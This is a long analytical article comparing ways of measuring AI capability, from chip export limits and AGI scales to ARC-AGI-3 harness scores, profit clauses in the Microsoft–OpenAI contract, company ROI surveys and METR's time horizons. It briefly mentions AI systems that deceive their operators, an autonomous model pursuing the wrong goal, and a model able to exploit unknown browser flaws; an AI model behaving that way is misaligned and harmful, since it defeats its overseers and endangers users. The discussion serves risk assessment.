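The weaker chips that China received are good evidence that the 2023 limits worked. Matching the processing performance of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, with the extra cost of buying, powering and connecting them. This does not show that the 2022 limits worked, because the H800 kept all of the H100's processing performance.

People who think the limits failed can point to what the H20 did well. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement began, so buyers clearly found the chip useful. As Goodhart's law would predict, Nvidia designed the chip for the score and was free to improve everything the score left out. The score still kept some meaning, because the H20 is a poor chip for large training runs.

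Both readings are partly right, because they concern different uses of a chip. The 2023 limits made training more expensive, and total processing performance is a suitable measure for that purpose. But the 2022 aims also included limiting surveillance, intelligence analysis and faster military decisions, which depend on running models as well as training them. Given those aims, the limits should have covered the H20, but for over a year they did not.

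A broader objection is that any limit gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. It also reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath in December 2026 that some restricted chips had reached China. Huawei's position is relevant to whether to restrict sales at all, and smuggling is relevant to how to enforce the limits, but neither is a reason to prefer one measure of a chip over another.

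A rule that restricts any chip above either a processing limit or a memory limit would serve the aims of the 2022 controls better than a processing limit alone. The January 2026 rule has this form, but its limits are so high that the H200, which outperforms the H20 on both measures, qualifies for review.

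## Levels of general intelligence and other capability scales

Export limits apply to chips before anyone knows what a model trained on them can do. Other measures compare the finished system with people. Many refer to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

Google DeepMind, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments) and researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have each published a scale of AI capability. These scales might seem useful for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, how to plan training for workers, and whether a laboratory may announce that it has built AGI.

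### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the "Levels of AGI" as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They rate a system by its *performance*, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its *generality*, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
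|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
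| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none |

The version of September 2025 calls Level 4 "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso", but still gives the 2023 ratings.

Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the standard it reaches on *most* non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but did most other tasks less well, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. They recommend that developers also publish the mix of levels behind such a rating.

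Morris and colleagues deliberately left out a benchmark. They also did not fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Until someone settles both, a rating is an informed judgement on which experts may disagree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who study the governance of AI agents, object that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They would use five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

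A separate scale describes *autonomy*, meaning how people and the system divide the work:

- **Level 0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **Level 1, tool:** a person controls the task and automates minor parts of it.
- **Level 2, consultant:** the AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals as they go.
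- **Level 4, expert:** the AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task.
- **Level 5, agent:** the AI works on its own.

More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose which level to use.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD developed its nine indicators over five years to help policymakers understand what AI can do and compare it with human abilities. Each indicator has five levels. They cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; robotic intelligence; and the manipulation of objects. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report, published in 2025, and another 25 reviewed it.

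Level 1 covers abilities that AI mastered long ago, and a system at Level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD assigns a level only if a system consistently and reliably has most aspects of the capability described there, so a single impressive demonstration is not enough.

The nine ratings describe the best AI systems in each field, from language models to robots, so no single system has to reach them all. They date from November 2024 and predate all of today's leading models. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version because of the framework's limitations.

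### Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To replace vague arguments about how close AGI is with a number, it scores AI systems in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

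| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which means it could not keep learning from experience. Users worked around this by putting whole documents into each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround makes a model look more general than it is.

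The total hides such gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent on speed gets 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes this to the simple average, which lets an outstanding result in one domain offset a complete lack of ability in another. If the score were the lowest domain result, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one option. They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system with a total of 90 points and no ability to store memories would be severely impaired.

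Researchers have started to use the scores for other purposes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its AI scores from the 2025 table and reduces the domains to two dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing. Anyone applying its results to current AI would first need to test newer models.

Google DeepMind also moved towards profiles. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties that a general system should have: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose this procedure:

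1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

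The result is ten percentages, each with its uncertainty, but no overall level. The comparison group has changed since 2023. Most adults can't program, so a system could beat half of this sample at programming and still be far below Competent on the 2023 scale, which would compare it only with programmers.

Good tests do not yet exist for several of the faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to build them, hosted on Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

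### Why a higher level need not mean more danger

Stockfish is a chess program that beats every human player, so it has the highest performance level on Google DeepMind's scale. It can only play chess and poses no threat, but a law that required safeguards for every system at Level 3 or above would still cover it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar example of a future self-driving car that drives better than any human. The car would be highly autonomous and highly skilled, but it would pose a negligible risk of people losing control of AI because it could do little besides drive. It would still need road-safety rules because it could hit a pedestrian.

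The opposite error is more serious: a rule based on either scale could miss a dangerous model. A model might misread pictures, forget every conversation and be mediocre at most office work, but find and exploit unknown software flaws better than 90 per cent of security professionals. Its overall level would be Emerging, the same as ChatGPT's in 2023. It might also score below GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because none of the ten domains measures skill at cyberattacks.

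Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid may arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues write that the order in which a system gains its skills matters, for instance if it learns a lot of chemical engineering before it gets good at ethical reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a strong model overall, but its case also shows why testers have to examine dangerous skills separately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Experts who tested it without the usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers. The released version refuses advanced requests such as writing a working exploit. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability cited in the same announcement,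 Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, so general ability alone would not have singled Astra out.

Morris and colleagues connect their levels to risk, but a higher level can reduce some risks while increasing others. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes than an Emerging one, but would put more people out of work. They expect most harm below the Expert level to come from human actions, such as deliberate misuse. They think extreme risks, such as a system that deceives the people running it, are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels.

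They also argue that risk depends on autonomy, which the capability level doesn't determine. Suppose a company uses a model to handle invoices. If the model drafts each payment and a clerk approves it, the clerk can fix a mistake in a minute. If the same model sends the payments itself, a mistake costs the company money, and a model that pursued the wrong goal could do far more damage.

Limiting a model's autonomy does much less to prevent misuse. Someone planning an attack needs the model only as a consultant that answers questions, and anyone who downloads a model can decide how much autonomy to give it. The autonomy scale is useful for deciding how a hospital or bank should deploy a model, but a regulator worried about attackers has to look at capability and access.

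None of the three scales should therefore decide whether a model needs safeguards. The performance levels can help if testers apply them to a single dangerous skill. For example, "better than 90 per cent of professional penetration testers" is a much clearer capability threshold than "Expert AGI". Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous skills in a future AGI benchmark, and suggest matching test items to the safety levels in Anthropic's policy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict risk. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework covers only ability, say testers also need to examine what a system tends to do.

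### Planning training for workers

The OECD indicators are the best of the three for planning training, because they separate the abilities that jobs require, including physical ones. A later OECD measure, described in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, compares AI's abilities in the nine domains with those each occupation needs. Occupations with a smaller gap between the two are more exposed.

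In an invented example, AI has reached Level 3 in language and Level 2 in everything else. A records clerk needs Level 3 in language and Level 2 in problem solving, so there is no gap. A care assistant needs Level 4 in both social interaction and manipulation, so each gap is two levels. A government with money for one training programme would have reason to look at the clerks first.

It should then find out more about the clerks' work. The OECD stresses that exposure doesn't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation, how tasks fit together and whether employers adopt the technology. The ratings for different domains can come from different systems, but an employer needs one system that combines the abilities. The levels are ordinal, so adding up a job's gaps would give a misleading total. A course designed in 2026 using ratings from 2024 may also prepare people for work that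 AI can already do.

A single level of general intelligence is much less helpful, since it doesn't show which jobs are affected. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement at the Expert level, but they define their levels by what a system could do, regardless of whether anyone uses it. A system can therefore reach a level years before laws or customers allow it to replace anyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to transform a society, a technology must not only be general but also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation. Their profile may still help an employer see why a system fails at a job, such as being unable to remember what a customer asked for last week.

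### Announcing AGI

The Levels of AGI and the Hendrycks score best fit the decision to announce AGI, because both describe what a laboratory claims to have built. Morris and colleagues think their Competent level matches most earlier definitions of AGI, but a laboratory that claimed this level today would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines how well different definitions can settle such claims, and finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them. Certification and later revisions also remain tied to Google DeepMind, which would be judging its own products and its competitors'.

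Hendrycks and colleagues set a definite endpoint of 100 points. They describe the tasks in enough detail for anyone to grade a system, and accept that different graders will reach different totals. Outsiders can therefore check a laboratory's claim, but a laboratory can also pick a generous grader. The natural equivalent on the OECD's scale would be Level 5 on all nine indicators. A language model can't meet that standard without a robot body, and the OECD did not design the scale for announcing such milestones.

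Some definitions of AGI measure something other than intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone did.

A claim of AGI is easier to refute than to establish. As Morris and colleagues point out, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To support the claim, a laboratory would need a broad set of tests that it hadn't chosen to suit its model. The private tests and independent checks that Burnell and colleagues propose would meet this need. Until those tests exist, a laboratory that announces AGI should at least say which definition it is using, publish the full results, and describe the conditions of each test, which can change a score greatly.

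### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On the day Astra launched in September 2026, it had two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public before launch and reports that humans can solve every game. Scoring also considers how many actions a player needs, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

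A model can't play by itself. A program called a *harness* shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's model. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

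ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with no reasoning effort, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two headline figures. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

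According to ARC Prize, the Standard score compares models when they all use the same minimal interface, while the adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under the Standard conditions.

In its announcement, OpenAI gives only the higher figure and claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". It says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark. OpenAI had made the same case in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

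OpenAI's table nevertheless puts Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for Sol, its predecessor. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness Astra scores 62.7 per cent, which is eight times Sol's score and still a very large improvement.

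OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its harness. Customers will use Astra with these features, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, because a model tested without its usual tools doesn't perform as it will in use. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, so they propose giving human participants the same tools. ARC Prize's participants had no scratch pad or code interpreter. It therefore treats Astra's results in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

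The Standard score is better for comparing laboratories, while the adapter score is better for customers who want to know how Astra will perform in OpenAI's products. Safety testers should also measure dangerous skills with the best harness available, since an attacker would use one and a test on a minimal interface could badly underestimate what the model can do. The games involve no dangerous skills, so neither score is evidence about how much harm Astra could cause.

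The two scores don't establish AGI either. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. With the adapter at maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize also says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

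## Profit and return on investment as measures of what AI can do

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for the right to sell products based on its technology. The contract was worth billions of dollars, but for several years its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights once OpenAI built AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

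Microsoft and OpenAI therefore had to agree on what AGI was. Their 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against them, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Lawyers could argue at length about which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it is "most".

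A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this threshold as a condition added to the older definition.

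### Why profit suited the contract

OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. Microsoft put in about $13 billion by early 2023 and aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a law professor who testified for Musk said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their target returns, and that any further profits would go to its nonprofit.

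A profit condition suits this kind of arrangement. Microsoft risked earning nothing on its investment, and it would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the promised return. Profit is also easier to check than intelligence, because auditors already measure it. However, the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate the profits. An auditor can confirm that a company has earned $100 billion, but deciding whether its systems could earn that much requires a forecast, which the two companies might well have disputed.

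Profit is a much weaker measure of what the technology can do. Suppose an AI company sells $50 billion of services a year and spends $45 billion on providing them. Its profit is $5 billion a year, so it would take 20 years to earn $100 billion. If cheaper chips cut its costs to $25 billion, it would take only four years with the same model. A company with the best model in the world can also lose money if it spends heavily on training the next one. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was making a loss and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

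The investors' entitlements also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's target was due to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, and would have risen from $92 billion to about $191 billion in four years. If the AGI condition followed those entitlements, a system that met the condition in 2025 could have failed to meet it in 2029 without getting any worse.

Profit is an even worse measure of how dangerous a model is. A company has no sales from a model it considers too dangerous to release, and it earns nothing when an attacker downloads a free one. A very profitable model may only be good at harmless tasks such as writing advertisements.

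### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). That month the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft (2025) set out what would depend on the panel's decision, and Microsoft (2026) announced quite different terms six months later.

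| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell developers access to its models | only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | on any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
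| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

A panel could have looked at what the models do, which profit doesn't measure. But the October announcement did not give the definition that the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition was unchanged. GeekWire reports that the October deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the definition was still the one reported in 2024, it had become hard to apply, because there was no longer a maximum profit for the investors to be entitled to.

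The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. It makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion and attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. The Information put the cap on the payments at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

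Dates and a cap are a better solution than profit or a panel because the companies wanted to settle how long OpenAI would pay Microsoft and how much. They didn't need to measure AI to do that.

### The claim that 95 per cent of company pilots failed

The opposite mistake is to conclude from poor returns that AI can't do much. In the summer of 2025 many people drew this conclusion from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite investing $30–40 billion. NANDA is a project linked to the MIT Media Lab that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

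MIT NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land. None of these is a random sample of companies. MIT NANDA based its success rates on the interviews rather than company accounts, and called the rates "directionally accurate".

The 95 per cent figure concerns AI tools built for a particular task by the company or a vendor. Sixty per cent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into production. The other 95 per cent therefore include many organisations that never ran a pilot. On these figures, 75 per cent of the organisations that ran a pilot failed to reach production (15 out of every 20).

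Even the 5 per cent is very uncertain. If it refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 16 per cent.

A tool counted as a success if users or executives remarked that it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money was therefore a failure, although its return was not zero. An executive's praise could also make a tool a success even if nobody had measured its effect. Press reports changed the definition. Fortune (2025) described the successful 5 per cent as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is much harder to achieve than a lasting gain in productivity.

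NANDA also reported that large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use. A pilot that started in early 2025 could have been going well and still have had no effect on profit when the study came out that July.

Investors who sold shares that August took the study as evidence against AI as a whole, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that this was not exactly what the research had found, and much of the study contradicts it. About 83 per cent of pilots of general-purpose chatbots led to adoption. Employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT, even though the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. If so, the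 poor return on the tool came from how the vendor had built it, not from the model.

NANDA blamed the poor returns mainly on tools that don't remember feedback, adapt to their setting or fit into the way people work, rather than on the quality of the models. This separates returns from capability slightly too sharply, because being unable to learn from experience is a limit on what a model can do. Users and managers who rated the barriers to wider use also put model quality second, behind resistance to new tools. The poor returns are therefore some evidence about capability in 2025, but they can't show how much of the problem lay in the models.

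Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the study lacks thorough sourcing and serves an agenda, since it promotes the kind of agent technology that NANDA develops. Because data is missing, outsiders can't check how the researchers classified each organisation. NANDA's interest in the result makes this more of a problem, though it doesn't by itself make the figures wrong.

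### Company earnings in McKinsey's surveys

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys a larger group of companies about AI every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people surveyed in May and June. Thirty-seven per cent attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI. Only about 6 per cent both attributed at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant.

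The share of people or organisations that appear to benefit from AI depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as a benefit | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A marked and sustained effect from a task-specific tool | 5% of organisations | MIT NANDA |
| At least 5% of EBIT, and "significant" value | 6% of respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Any positive effect on EBIT | 37% of respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
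| An improvement in the respondent's own productivity | 80% of respondents who use AI at work | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The first two figures are close, but they count different things in different samples, so neither confirms the other. McKinsey's figures are also self-reported. An executive can see that earnings rose, but not what they would have been without AI. Employees may overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

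The 37 per cent is close to the 39 per cent that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported the year before. But among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share whose organisation was scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. Since the earnings figure covers organisations of all sizes, it can't show whether the large ones that adopted agents gained anything.

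The share can also stay the same while the size of the effect changes. If AI's contribution to a company's EBIT grew from 1 to 4 per cent, the company would be among the 37 per cent, but not the 6 per cent, both times. So the survey is evidence that financial benefits haven't spread to many more companies, but the benefits may have grown at companies that already had them.

Leading AI models improved greatly between McKinsey's 2025 survey and the next one. The 2025 survey closed in July, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the results are not evidence of a lack of progress in the models. Nearly three-quarters of the 6 per cent that McKinsey calls high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned how they work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This suggests that reorganisation matters, although successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

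Some savings also reduce another company's sales. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because it could build the same functions with AI coding tools. The organisation's costs may fall, but the software company loses revenue, so adding their results together would hide much of what the tools did.

### Code, releases and downloads

The apparent effect of AI also depends on which stage of the work someone measures. Suppose AI coding tools raise a software company's coding activity by 180 per cent and its releases by 30 per cent, while its downloads stay the same.

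Coding activity has risen by 180%, but releases have risen by only 30%. Part of this gap could be because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. AI could also produce more code than a task needs, in which case activity overstates the gain.

Downloads depend on users as well as developers, and people have limited time to try new software. In this example, the average release gets 23 per cent fewer downloads even if every release is as good as before. If total downloads don't rise, the new releases may be worse, they may compete for the same users, or users may not have found them yet.

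Someone who wants to know how much of a programmer's work a model can do should start with the code and check its quality. A manager deciding whether to pay for coding tools should look at releases and their cost. Downloads are better for estimating the benefit to the public, although a download doesn't show that anyone found the program useful. In the example, an investor who looked only at downloads could conclude that AI had barely changed the company, while a programmer who looked only at code could expect the company's output to almost triple.

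### The case for economic measures

Economic measures are harder to game than benchmarks. A developer can train a model on test questions, but it is much harder to get thousands of customers to keep paying for a product that doesn't work. Revenue can still be inflated when AI companies invest in and buy from one another. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Anyone who adds up the industry's revenue has to separate such deals from outside demand.

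Sales also reflect reliability, which many benchmarks capture poorly. Getting 95 per cent of steps right would be an excellent score on most tests. But if a task has 20 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, it finishes only 36 per cent of attempts without an error (0.95<sup>20</sup>). A customer who needs the whole task done will notice this quickly. Revenue also has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do.

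The AI Futures Project, a research group, uses revenue as one basis for its forecasts of AI progress. Revenue suits this purpose better than profit because a growing company may spend everything it earns on new models. The simplest revenue-based forecast extends past growth until revenue reaches a level that only much more capable AI could plausibly earn.

Both the growth rate of revenue and the level that would indicate a given capability are uncertain. An imaginary company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would reach $1 trillion in about 3.6 years if its revenue tripled every year, and in about 5.6 years if it doubled. A forecaster who thinks that AI able to do most office work would earn $10 trillion gets about 5.7 and 9 years instead. Forecasters can base a forecast on revenue, but they still have to judge what level of capability corresponds to a given sum.

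Four things loosen the link between capability and revenue:

- **Delay.** Companies need time to test a model, sign contracts and change how people work, so this year's revenue partly reflects last year's models.
- **Price.** If a developer cuts its price by 90 per cent and customers use five times as much, its revenue halves, although the model is no worse and people rely on it more.
- **Competition.** A developer with the only good model can charge a lot for it. Once rivals offer something equally good, the price falls towards the cost of running it, and customers get most of the benefit.
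- **Adoption costs.** A company may have to reorganise its data, retrain staff and check the model's work before it gains anything. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Most of these factors make revenue understate what models can do, but some can have the opposite effect. A company with a large sales force or a popular office suite, for example, can sell more of a mediocre model than a small laboratory sells of a better one. High revenue from outside customers is therefore fairly good evidence that people find AI useful, while low revenue is weak evidence that it is incapable. Similarly, a company that saves millions with a tool has shown that the tool can do the job, but a pilot may fail for reasons that have little to do with the model.

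An investor mostly wants to know what a company will earn, so they should study revenue, prices and costs, and treat capability as one influence on them. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could do a job should measure its ability to do that job directly, and use revenue to check whether the ability holds up outside the test. Revenue is much less useful to a safety regulator, because a model can become able to help with a cyberattack long before it earns its developer a profit. American state laws still use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

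## METR's time horizon as evidence about jobs, investment and danger

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tries to measure directly how much of a person's work AI models can do. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Benchmarks also saturate so quickly that none covered both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks and timing people on them. METR's main finding was that the 50 per cent horizon of the leading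 models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest, in which a programmer has to match payments across time zones and currencies. It took experts almost 24 hours on average.

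METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on the time its own quality checks took.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, and staff check the runs for cheating.
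3. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours at 50 per cent success and 49 minutes at 80 per cent, which makes b about 0.77. The curve predicts that the model completes 67 per cent of two-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 24-hour tasks.

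A horizon of 4.9 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What people have concluded from the chart

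*How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026 that ran in The Star, reports that investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending. It also reports that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, and that optimists cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers took METR's original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

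In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) told policymakers that METR's time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. METR also uses the horizon in safety assessments. When it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes as part of the evidence.

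In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors published a METR note on the measure's limitations. He stood by the long-run doubling time and by a projection that models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) around 2030. He thought the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less, and that many people overstated its precision.

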